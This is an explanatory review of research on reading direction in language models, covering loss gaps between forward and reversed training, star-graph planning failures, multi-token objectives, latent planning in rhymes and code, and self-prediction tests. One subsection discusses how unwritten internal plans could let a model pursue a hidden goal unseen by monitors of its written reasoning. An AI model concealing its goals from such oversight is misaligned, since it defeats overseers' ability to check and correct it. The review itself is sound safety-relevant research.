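| Right to left | 0 | 1.39 | 1.1 | 1.91 | 4.4 |

Real models come close to this equality, but the right-to-left model nearly always does slightly worse.

### The measured gap

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of models with 405 million weights on about 27 billion tokens of web text. The models in each pair had the same network, data and settings, but one read the tokens left to right and the other right to left. In English, the left-to-right model ended with an average loss of 2.88 nats per token and the right-to-left model with 2.902. In French, the losses were 2.788 and 2.862.

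These small gaps of 0.8% and 2.7% add up over a passage. Over the 256 tokens that the models read at a time, a difference of 0.022 nats per token comes to 5.6 nats. The left-to-right model therefore gives a typical English passage about 280 times the probability that the right-to-left model does.

The left-to-right model had a lower loss than the right-to-left model in all eleven languages tested, including Tagalog, which puts the verb first. Over four repeated runs in Greek, the loss averaged 2.802 left to right and 2.871 right to left, and varied by at most 0.005, so the random starting point can't explain the gap. Training the tokenizer on reversed text made almost no difference.

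The gap depends on the model's size and the length of its context. In French it grew from 0.15% in a model with 5 million weights to 2.65% in one with 405 million, and in English the smallest model did slightly better from right to left. The gap also grew as the context lengthened from 16 to 512 tokens. A model limited to two tokens at a time only has to learn how often each pair occurs, which is equally easy in both directions. The asymmetry therefore seems to come mostly from relations between distant parts of a text.

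Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in 27 models trained on neuroscience papers. The left-to-right models had a slightly but consistently lower loss than those trained on reversed text, and the gap widened with model size. Models trained on text in a fixed shuffled order did far worse than both, perhaps because shuffling, unlike reversing, separates neighbouring words.

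People show a similar asymmetry. Papadopoulos and colleagues recount that in 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next or previous letter of a text. Guessing the previous letter felt much harder to them, but their scores were only slightly worse.

### Multiplying and factoring

The equality holds for perfect models, so the gap must come from what real networks learn. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some calculations are easy in one direction and hard in the other. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but finding the primes from their product is so hard that much of modern encryption relies on that difficulty.

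The models were trained on 100 million strings, each with two primes below 100,000, the smaller one first, followed by their product. The table compares the trained models' losses with those of perfect models.

| Model | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, perfect | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.6 |
| Left to right, trained | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.2 |
| Right to left, perfect | 0 | 0 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
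| Right to left, trained | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 30.0 |

The left-to-right model predicted the primes as well as possible and partly learned to multiply. The right-to-left model had to start with the product, and it was poor at recognising which numbers are products of two primes. It learned almost nothing about finding the larger prime from the product, with a loss of 8.41 compared with 8.98 if it had not seen the product. Given the larger prime, it could find the smaller one almost perfectly, because that only takes a division.

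Luo and colleagues object that such tests reverse the logic of a problem rather than the order of its tokens. That objection seems mistaken here, because both models read the same strings in opposite orders and the theoretical totals are equal.

In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested whether one direction is harder in itself by training models with 2 billion weights on four-digit multiplication in two formats. When the equations had the form m × n = p, the left-to-right model ended with a loss of 0.86 and the right-to-left model with 0.94. When they had the form p = m × n, the two losses swapped. In both directions, models did better when they saw the factors before the product.

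### Sparse rules

Ordinary text contains little multiplication, so Papadopoulos and colleagues also make a more general argument about sparse rules, in which each output depends on only a few inputs. Undoing a sparse rule usually takes a denser one. Suppose each string consists of four random bits, x₁ to x₄, and then four bits that follow from them:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₁ + x₂, y₃ = x₂ + x₃, y₄ = x₃ + x₄

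where 1 + 1 counts as 0. A left-to-right model needs at most two of the x bits to work out each y. A right-to-left model reads the y bits first and then has to predict x₄, which equals y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄. With 20 bits in the same pattern, it would have to combine all 20.

In experiments with strings of this kind, models learned sparse rules more easily than dense ones. The researchers also trained one model in each direction until it had almost mastered a rule, changed a few entries of the rule, and trained both models for another 400 steps. After six changes, the left-to-right model had a loss of 0.367 and the right-to-left model 0.387. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it isn't much larger than the reported margins of about 0.013.

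Sparsity explains how a gap can arise, but not why it favours the same direction in every language tested. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that people can only teach each other new patterns that are easy to learn in the order they hear and read them. Languages would then accumulate patterns that are sparse forwards and denser backwards. This is plausible, but they tested it only on artificial strings, and it doesn't explain why the gap is more than three times as large in French as in English.

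Yin and colleagues also found that right-to-left models ended with a higher loss than matched left-to-right ones, but they give a different reason. They write that the text before a token is on average more informative about it than the text after it. That can't be true of whole texts, because the chain rule makes the two averages equal.

### A loss that is blind to direction

Models trained on forward and reversed text have measurably different learning curves. In Greek, the gap between the two directions was more than ten times the variation between runs. The measurements contradict the prediction in *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) that matched models trained in the two directions will have indistinguishable learning curves. The paper argues that the next-token loss is the same for a body of text and its reversal.

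The problem is that the proof reverses the causal mask along with the text. For example, the text ab becomes ba when reversed. Under a reversed mask, each token can use only the tokens to its right, so the network still predicts a first and then b from a. The proof therefore shows only that the layout of the text doesn't matter if the order of prediction stays the same. An actual right-to-left model keeps the ordinary mask, so it predicts b first and then a from b, which is a different task.

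The best possible loss is still the same in both directions, and in that sense the objective doesn't depend on direction. But a model can't reach that loss on English without learning English word order, which counts against Sahasrabudhe's worry that such an objective ignores the asymmetry of language. In *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave reversed text to a Llama 2 model trained on ordinary text. Its loss was high at first and fell only with further training.

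*Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) does report a directional gap in a follow-up experiment. The training data paired random eight-character strings, with five different A strings for each B string. Predicting A from B has a minimum loss of ln 5, about 1.61, because five answers are equally correct. With each direction's minimum subtracted, a small transformer's loss was 0.91 from A to B and 2.07 from B to A. This gap of 1.16 compares with 0.22 in a simpler network without attention, and Sahasrabudhe attributes the difference to the causal transformer architecture.

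However, the transformer read both tasks from left to right, so the experiment compares two kinds of question, not two reading directions. When each B had only one A, the gap disappeared. Going from B to A also required the model to memorise 40,000 different answers, compared with 8,000 from A to B. The number of answers strongly affects the loss, which was 3.60 for A to B when that task also had 40,000 answers.

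### Answering multiple-choice questions backwards

The gap remains in larger models. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 2 and 8 billion weights on 350 billion tokens, and the right-to-left models had a loss 2.1 to 2.4% higher than the left-to-right ones. Yet the right-to-left models did better on four of 11 multiple-choice tests, and these were the same four for both model sizes and both training datasets. The table shows those four tests and three of the others for the larger models.

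| Test | Left to right | Right to left |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 39.2% | 45.0% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 45.0% | 48.4% |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 30.0% | 31.0% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 38.9% | 37.1% |
| ARC (school science) | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 71.6% | 49.2% |

To choose an answer with the left-to-right models, the researchers computed how probable each answer was given the question, and adjusted for the answer's length. With the right-to-left models, they computed how probable the question was given each answer. They offer three explanations for the results, which they call calibration, computability and conditional entropy.

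Calibration concerns how a model spreads probability over different wordings. In the paper's example, the question is "Who barks?" and the options are "dog" and "cat". A left-to-right model might give "dog" a probability of 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4. It would choose "cat", because "puppy" takes probability away from "dog" without being an option. A right-to-left model might give the question a probability of 0.9 given the answer "dog" and 0.4 given "cat", so it would correctly choose "dog".

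But a left-to-right model could do the same. By Bayes' rule,

P(question | answer) = P(question) × P(answer | question) / P(answer)

and P(question) is the same for every option. If the word "dog" has a probability of 0.2 without the question and "cat" has 0.6, as in the example, the ratios are 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, so "dog" wins. Zhang and colleagues didn't give their left-to-right models this correction. When they put P(answer) back into the score of a right-to-left model with 2 billion weights, it kept its lead on only one of the four tests with a length adjustment, and on none without. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from the scoring rule.

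Computability refers to the argument that one direction can be harder to compute than the other, as factoring a number is harder than multiplying its factors. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this matters much for these tests, because most of the questions require only recall and basic reasoning.

The researchers' preferred explanation is conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one part of a text after the model has seen the other. If many answers could follow a question but each answer fits few questions, working backwards should be easier. They estimated this uncertainty from a single ten-token sample per question, and the direction with lower uncertainty usually had higher accuracy. But CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA, two of the four tests on which the right-to-left models did better, did not fit this pattern.

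The multiplication models give mixed support. A four-digit product can have several pairs of factors, which leaves an average uncertainty of 1.49 nats. Supplying one factor removes this uncertainty. When the right-to-left model worked from product to factors, supplying one factor raised its accuracy only from 59.7% to 60.9%, which is within the margin of error. Supplying one factor to the left-to-right model in the other format raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%.

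### Checking solutions with a right-to-left model

Yin and colleagues found larger differences on tests that require a model to write its answer. At 7 billion weights, their left-to-right model correctly answered 57.3% of the questions in one trivia test, and their right-to-left model 39.1%. On school mathematics problems, the left-to-right model scored 16.8% and the right-to-left model 1.7%.

The mathematics test was especially awkward for the right-to-left model because, given the question, it had to write the last line of the solution first and work backwards. It therefore could not use the working to calculate the answer in steps. The large difference in scores is weak evidence of how well the two models had learned mathematics in general.

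A right-to-left model may be more useful for checking solutions than for writing them. In the method that Yin and colleagues call Reverse Reward, a left-to-right model writes 64 solutions y to a problem x, and the program picks the one with the highest value of

P_forward(y | x)^(1−λ) × P_reverse(x | y)^λ

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the right-to-left model. The second factor is the probability of the problem given the solution. If a solution ignores one of the conditions in the problem, the right-to-left model has less reason to expect that condition, and the score should fall. In one of their examples, a solution that overlooked the restart of a download lost to a correct one in this way.

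For perfect models, Bayes' rule turns the logarithm of the score into log P(y | x) − λ log P(y), plus a constant. A perfect left-to-right model could calculate this by itself, so any benefit from the second model has to come from the two models making different errors.

The method improved all three mathematics models tested. The strongest model solved 78.0% of a set of 500 competition problems when it always took the most probable next token, and 80.8% with the method. On the AIME 2024, an advanced school competition, its accuracy rose from 16.7% to 23.3%, but that is a gain of only two problems out of 30.

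The comparison doesn't show how much the right-to-left model contributed. Yin and colleagues also compared their method with picking one of the 64 solutions at random, but not with picking the most common answer or the solution to which the left-to-right model gave the highest probability. They had also trained the right-to-left model on another 100,000 mathematics examples before using it as a checker.

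### What the average leaves out

An average gap of 0.02 nats could come from a slight disadvantage on every token or a severe one on very few. For example, a right-to-left model might match its left-to-right counterpart everywhere except on one token in 400, where its loss is 10 nats instead of 2. It would give those tokens a probability of about 0.005% instead of 14%, but its average loss would be only 0.02 nats higher. If those tokens were names, the model would have lost most of its ability to recall them despite the small average gap.

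Differences between the two directions can also cancel out across texts. Yu and colleagues trained a network with 7 billion weights from scratch on forward and reversed text, and found almost the same average loss in both directions. The differences for individual texts centred on zero, and more than half of the texts were easier to predict in reverse. For example, a gardening article about ladybirds was easier in reverse, while a repetitive page from a software manual was easier forwards.

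Yu and colleagues also averaged the losses at each position across the texts. The forward loss stayed fairly level, while the reverse loss started higher and fell below it as the context grew. Luo and colleagues point out that this comparison by position leaves out each text's first and last tokens, so the forward and reverse totals need not be equal even in theory.

A higher loss does not always lead to worse answers. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) had models choose between real neuroscience abstracts and versions with altered results. The models trained on reversed text had a higher loss than those trained on forward text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. The 2025 study repeated the test with a better-matched design and also found no significant difference.

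The gap in loss compares how well two models predict the same text, each in its own order. It doesn't measure how well either model answers a reverse query about a particular fact, which starts from the other end of the fact.

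## Planning ahead while writing one word at a time

A left-to-right model writes the start of a sentence before the end, even when the start depends on the end. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model has to choose "an" over "a" before it writes the noun. A perfect left-to-right model would choose correctly, but training on the next token doesn't necessarily teach a real network to look ahead. This training fails completely on one simple task. Still, some large language models represent a word well before they write it.

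### A task with one difficult step

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that requires looking ahead only once. A star graph has a central node with several arms of equal length. This one has two:

- 5 → 12 → 40 → 7 → 31
- 5 → 88 → 3 → 64 → 19

The prompt lists the eight connections in random order, then gives the start, 5, and the goal, 31. The model has to write the path 5, 12, 40, 7, 31. Its only decision is whether to go from 5 to 12 or to 88. It can decide by working backwards from the goal, since 7 leads to 31, 40 leads to 7 and 12 leads to 40.

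During training, the program supplies the correct earlier nodes, so the model can predict 40 by finding the connection that starts at 12, without considering the goal. It can predict 7 and 31 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the only loss left is on the first step. If the model guesses between the two arms, its loss on that step is ln 2, or about 0.69.

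This remaining loss gives the model little guidance. To choose 12, it has to do three lookups in a row, and a mistake in any of them makes its choice no better than a guess, so getting two of the three right doesn't reduce the loss. If the network could perform ten different operations at each lookup, only one of the 1,000 combinations would reduce the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the search would be much shorter if the network tended to repeat the same operation, because it would then have only ten possibilities to try.

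They trained several models on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of paths that the large version of GPT-2 got completely right.

| Arms | Nodes per path | Guessing an arm | Ordinary training | Answer reversed | Earlier nodes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
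| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, the model did no better than picking an arm at random. Mamba, a recurrent network, failed in the same way, so the problem isn't specific to transformers.

To confirm that the models had learned the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random first step. The models almost always followed that step's arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, except on graphs with 20 arms, which they struggled to learn at all. Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 on the first step alone, with the rest of the path removed, and it still only guessed. The problem is therefore that the shortcut lets the model predict the later nodes without learning anything from them about how to find the first, rather than that it draws the model away from a solution it would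 otherwise find.

Reversing the answer removes the difficulty. The model writes 31, 7, 40, 12, 5, and can find each node from the previous one with a single lookup. The prompt and the causal mask stay the same, and the prompt fully determines the path in either order, but the trained models learned to find the path only when writing it backwards. Left-to-right models do slightly better on ordinary text, as the previous section described, but on this task writing the answer backwards works much better.

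On the star graph, the model goes wrong at the first step. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node, a small model completed even 40-node paths with few errors. This failure differs from the accumulation of small errors, a more familiar objection to left-to-right models. For example, a model with a 1% chance of error on each token has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens.

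### Training objectives that look further ahead

The last column of the table shows one remedy. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier nodes of the answer with a meaningless token, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt and could not use the shortcut. GPT-2 learned three of the five shapes, and it learned the later nodes first, which suggests that it worked backwards from the goal. But it failed on the longest paths and on the graphs with the most arms, and smaller models trained from scratch mostly failed.

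Multi-token prediction keeps the correct earlier tokens visible but trains the model to predict several future tokens at each position. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, used a version with one shared network and k separate output layers. The loss is

loss = average over positions t of (1/k) × Σ −ln pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where the sum runs over m from 1 to k, and pₘ is the prediction of the token m places ahead. Setting k to 1 gives ordinary next-token training. When the model writes, it uses only the first output layer and produces one token at a time as usual.

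A model that predicted just one extra token could solve star graphs with two arms and five nodes per path. With 500,000 training examples, it scored 100%, while the ordinary model stayed at 50%.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the method helps only by making the shortcut less attractive. They used trees that branch at every node, where the shortcut doesn't work because the previous node no longer determines the next one. Ordinary models improved with more data on this task, but models trained to predict several tokens at once were still better in most settings. The largest gain came on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that requires finding true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% with seven-token training. On an arithmetic puzzle, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

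Huang and colleagues explain the benefit using a two-layer transformer and a graph with two arms and three nodes per path. To predict the middle node, the first layer has to find the goal and the second has to look up the node before it. Under ordinary training, each layer's training signal depends on what the other layer is doing. Here the extra token is the goal itself, and predicting it involves only the first layer, so that layer learns to find the goal independently of the second. The second layer then only has to learn the lookup.

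The graph in this proof is unusually easy. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) excludes graphs of this size from its tests because a model can solve them by returning the node next to the goal. The failure of next-token training in the proof may therefore be partly due to the simplified network. However, Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer trained on larger graphs.

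*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to predict both forward and backward. One network reads the beginning of a text and another reads the end. Using the output of both, the model predicts the token that follows the beginning and the token that precedes the end. A belief state is a summary of the text so far that contains everything needed to predict the rest.

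In the example above, the forward network reads the prompt. If the backward network reads nothing, the model has to predict the last node, 31, which it can copy from the prompt. If the backward network reads 31, the model has to predict 7, and if it reads 7 and 31, the model has to predict 40. Each training example therefore requires just one more lookup. To succeed, the forward network has to extract enough from the prompt to write the whole answer backwards, which makes the first step easy to choose.

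Hu and colleagues tested their model on three shapes of graph, including one with 20 nodes per path, and it solved them all. The model needs the backward network only during training, and then writes from left to right as other models do. A model trained with the earlier nodes hidden solved only the easiest shape. When the researchers removed either the backward network or the backward prediction, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

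They also prove that once a model has perfected the shortcut, learning the first step is at least as hard as learning parity, the task of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Parity is known to be hard to learn through gradual training because a method that ignores even one bit does no better than guessing.

Several of the same researchers also developed a method that uses less compute because it needs no second network to read the end of the text. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a left-to-right model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, and report that this also improves planning. Masked diffusion models can solve star graphs too, but *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that their training is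 unstable.

These experiments are evidence about direction itself because they keep the task the same while changing the objective or the order of the answer. They also show that the networks can solve the task, so *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to how next-token training searches for a solution.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) recounts how researchers have used the star graph as a counterexample to the view that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task. But one counterexample doesn't show how common the problem is. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that it also affects stories in which the author has to plan a backstory before writing the conflict it explains. A model could learn to predict the resolution from the backstory already on the page without ever learning to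 plan that backstory. They have not tested this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

### How many steps a model can plan

Xu and colleagues measured how far ahead a model can learn to plan on star graphs. They trained the model to predict only the first step, and used graphs of one depth at a time so that it could not learn easier cases first. They counted one planning step for each node on an arm after the centre, which makes four for the example above. A model passed at a given depth if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of arms, which is a lenient standard.

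A transformer with 1.6 million weights learned to plan three steps but failed at four. This fits the earlier results, because Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest paths took four steps. GPT-4o and a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights reached five steps after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, but it reached seven steps when they gave it worked examples and did not let it write out its reasoning.

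Finding the procedure seems to be harder than carrying it out. Models trained on five-step graphs could solve some graphs with up to eight steps, but models trained on graphs with six, seven or eight steps did no better than chance. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps when their training included both shallow and deep problems. When they trained models to write out the backward path before answering, the models learned to solve 20-step graphs in 20 training updates.

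Ordinary text resembles the mixed training more than the single-depth training. It contains many cases where looking one or two words ahead helps predict the next word, and a network could build on these. Failure on star graphs therefore doesn't rule out some planning in language models.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning by what an internal representation causes, and they require both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to the later word. Both kinds of planning can occur in a model that writes from left to right, so "backward" does not refer to right-to-left models.

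Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas", already represents "Austin" internally, and then writes "is Austin". If removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin", the model has planned forward. It has probably not planned backward, because "is" would be the obvious next word for any capital. In "is an accountant", by contrast, the choice of "an" depends on the noun.

Researchers can often train a probe, a simple classifier, to read a future word from a model's internal activity, but this doesn't meet the causal requirement. A probe could also predict the future output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. And a network's internal activity can contain information the network never uses. To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change it and see what the model writes.

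### A rhyme chosen in advance

Hanna and Ameisen based their definition on Anthropic's 2025 experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written the second line word by word and chosen a rhyming word only at the end.

The researchers instead found that Claude represented candidate rhymes before it started the line. At the line break, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the new line ended in "habit" and the words before it changed to fit. The same kind of intervention had no effect at other positions.

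They also inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time, often writing a different sentence to lead up to it. In a poem about moonlight, for example, "green" led to a line about a meadow and "rabbit" to one about a rabbit on a path. This is evidence of both forward and backward planning. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their method missed some features.

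### Choosing between "a" and "an"

To see how planning depends on model size, Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They gave the models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and checked whether the next word was the correct article.

All the models usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but only those with at least 14 billion weights reliably wrote "an" when it was needed. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, always wrote "a", and those with 4 and 8 billion were in between. In a similar test, the models read "There were 5 dogs but 4 left" and had to choose between "is" and "are". Some of the smaller models wrote "there are 1 dog" even though they could work out that one dog remained.

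Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that represented the coming noun, such as "accountant", and changed their strength. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely when the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely when the model had been wrong, even in the mid-sized models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. The changes had almost no effect when the correct article was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default.

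The "accountant" feature might have favoured "an" directly, because the two representations are similar. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features but kept all the other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, so the planning features must work largely through others, such as those that prepare the model to write an article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but a similar explanation is less plausible for the test with "is" and "are", where the verb and the number don't form a fixed phrase.

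Rhyming couplets showed much less planning. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

If the model planned backward from the rhyme, the intervention should also have changed the earlier words in the second line to prepare for the new rhyme. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without the intervention, then steered the model towards the new rhyme in both. The model produced that rhyme about equally often, so the words written under the intervention had not made it more likely. In a minority of couplets, the larger models did seem to plan short phrases such as "in the night", but not whole lines.

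Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on existing text may give models little pressure to plan, for the reason Bachmann and Nagarajan gave. If a model fails to choose "an", the text supplies it anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant" without having planned for it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might create more pressure, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

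### Where a model keeps the rhyme

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the information probes can read from models with the information the models use. They studied rhyming couplets in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the coming rhyme much better from internal activity at the line break than from activity at the first word of the new line. In ordinary text, probes predicted the word eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did.

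They then used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. For example, the model reads a line ending in "fright" while the researchers replace its activity at one position with the activity from a line ending in "fear". If the next line the model writes rhymes with "fear", the model must have used information from that position. The table shows how often this happened when they replaced the activity in every layer.

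| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

The first column isn't evidence of planning, because replacing the activity at "fright" is much like changing the word in the prompt. The line break has no sound of its own, so a model that depends on the activity there must have moved information about the rhyme to that position. Only the largest Gemma model depended on it. The probes also found this kind of information at the line break in the large Qwen and Llama models, but those models relied on the last word of the first line to produce the rhyme.

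In the large Gemma model, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of this move to five attention heads, the components that carry information between positions. Replacing only what these five heads carried from the last word to the line break shifted the rhyme 57% of the time. Replacing all the activity at the line break in a single layer shifted it 63% of the time in the layer where this worked best.

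Size alone can't explain these results, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and it measured the rhyme but not whether the rest of the line led up to it. The results show where Gemma keeps information about the rhyme, but not that Gemma plans the whole line as Claude did.

### A stricter test

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets out criteria for planning that apply to any text a model writes. A feature counts as planning only if it favours a word that the model writes later, and if suppressing the feature removes that word from the output and changes both the next word and at least one word between the two. If suppressing the feature has an effect only just before the later word, the model is improvising.

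By this standard, an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 model with 2 billion weights improvised the couplet about the carrot. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Its features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so a good rhyme doesn't prove that a model planned ahead.

The same model sometimes planned when writing code. In one problem, it had to sort pairs of values by the second value in each pair, which Python numbers 1. When the model wrote the comma after the name of the list, a feature for the later "1" was already active. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

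Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming problems that this model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and left the rest unclassified. Some were unclear because the later word already appeared in the prompt or because suppressing the feature produced nonsense. They also acknowledge that a feature may represent several unrelated things, so a feature that passes the test may have little to do with the later word.

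Before instruction tuning, Gemma solved all 11 improvised problems but only seven of the 13 planned ones. It did plan, but sometimes incorrectly. On one problem it represented both a correct and an incorrect formula, and it found the right answer when the researchers suppressed the incorrect one. This suggests that next-token training had already produced some planning and that instruction tuning improved the choice of plan. But the sample is small, and it favours the tuned model because the researchers included only problems the tuned model could solve.

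### Why unwritten plans matter for safety

Many developers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Hanna and Ameisen warn that latent planning could let a model pursue a hidden goal without leaving any sign in that text. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights, but planning ability increased with size.

Xu and colleagues think their results support reading models' reasoning. If models can't learn to make long plans internally, they have to write out the steps of a complex task, where people can check them. But training can extend this limit. A small transformer that first learned to write out its steps, and then gradually learned to do without them, could plan six steps internally on two-armed graphs, twice as many as before. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that real tasks may contain hints that star graphs lack. A harmful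 plan might also need only a few steps.

Looking for plans inside the network is difficult for a different reason. The experiments on couplets and code started from a later word that the researchers already knew or had chosen, then tested whether the model had prepared for it. But a hidden goal might influence many decisions without corresponding to a particular word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, and tracing its causes back through the network. They note that few researchers have tried this.

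## Predicting one's own answer before writing it

If a left-to-right model has already represented a later word internally, it might be able to answer questions about that word before writing it. People could then learn some of what the model plans to write by asking it, which is much easier than searching the network for those plans. Researchers have mostly tested this on short answers, because they can check a prediction by having the model write the answer.

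### Asking about an unwritten answer

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the main test. In one conversation, the researchers quoted a question to the model, such as "What is the next country: France, Japan, Portugal?", and asked what the second character of its answer would be. In a separate conversation, they asked the question itself. If the model answered "Somalia", the correct prediction was "o". The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning, and it answered the question at temperature 0, which means always taking the most probable next token.

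The researchers asked about a property of the answer because a model could reproduce the answer itself by ignoring the words around the quoted question. Other properties included the first, second or third word, whether a number was even, and whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

They then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, each pairing a hypothetical question with the correct property. The examples came from six datasets, including Wikipedia sentences to complete and lists of countries and colours. They tested the models on the same properties using six other datasets, including lists of animals and sentences from stories. A model that had learned to predict the second letter of a country's name therefore had to do the same for an animal's.

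Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on the new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. Before training, the models did about as well as a guesser who always gives the most common answer to each type of question. But on about half of the hypothetical questions, the untrained models refused or replied in the wrong form, which counted as errors. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to give a valid reply.

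Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) also found weak self-prediction without special training. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, they had models list five words associated with a target word, then asked in a new session which of several words had been on the list. The best model was right 63% of the time. The researchers compare this with 50% for guessing, but most of the words had not been on the lists, so always answering "no" would also have scored above 50%. The models instead tended to say that too many words had been on the list.

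### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

A model trained on 30,000 examples of its own behavior could learn to predict itself from patterns that any observer would notice. Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by training a second model to predict the first from the same kind of examples. They define introspection as a model correctly reporting a fact about itself that a stronger model could not report from the same training data.

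A Llama model with 70 billion weights predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's answers, predicted it only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted GPT-4o (49.4% against 36.6%), so the gap is not due to Llama being the better model. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one point in predicting itself. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

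The second model may have been at a disadvantage because the training questions addressed it as "you" even though the correct answers described another model. GPT-4o therefore had to learn to give Llama's answers instead of its own. Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to overcome this, and their early experiments supported that.

The models also learned to estimate how likely different properties of their answers were, although their training examples gave only the most likely property. Suppose a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then assign a 70% probability to the second letter being "a" and 30% to "e". On lists of animals, training Llama to predict itself cut the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while GPT-4o's error in predicting Llama was 21.3 points. Llama's advantage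 did not extend to every property, and it was absent for questions about ethical choices.

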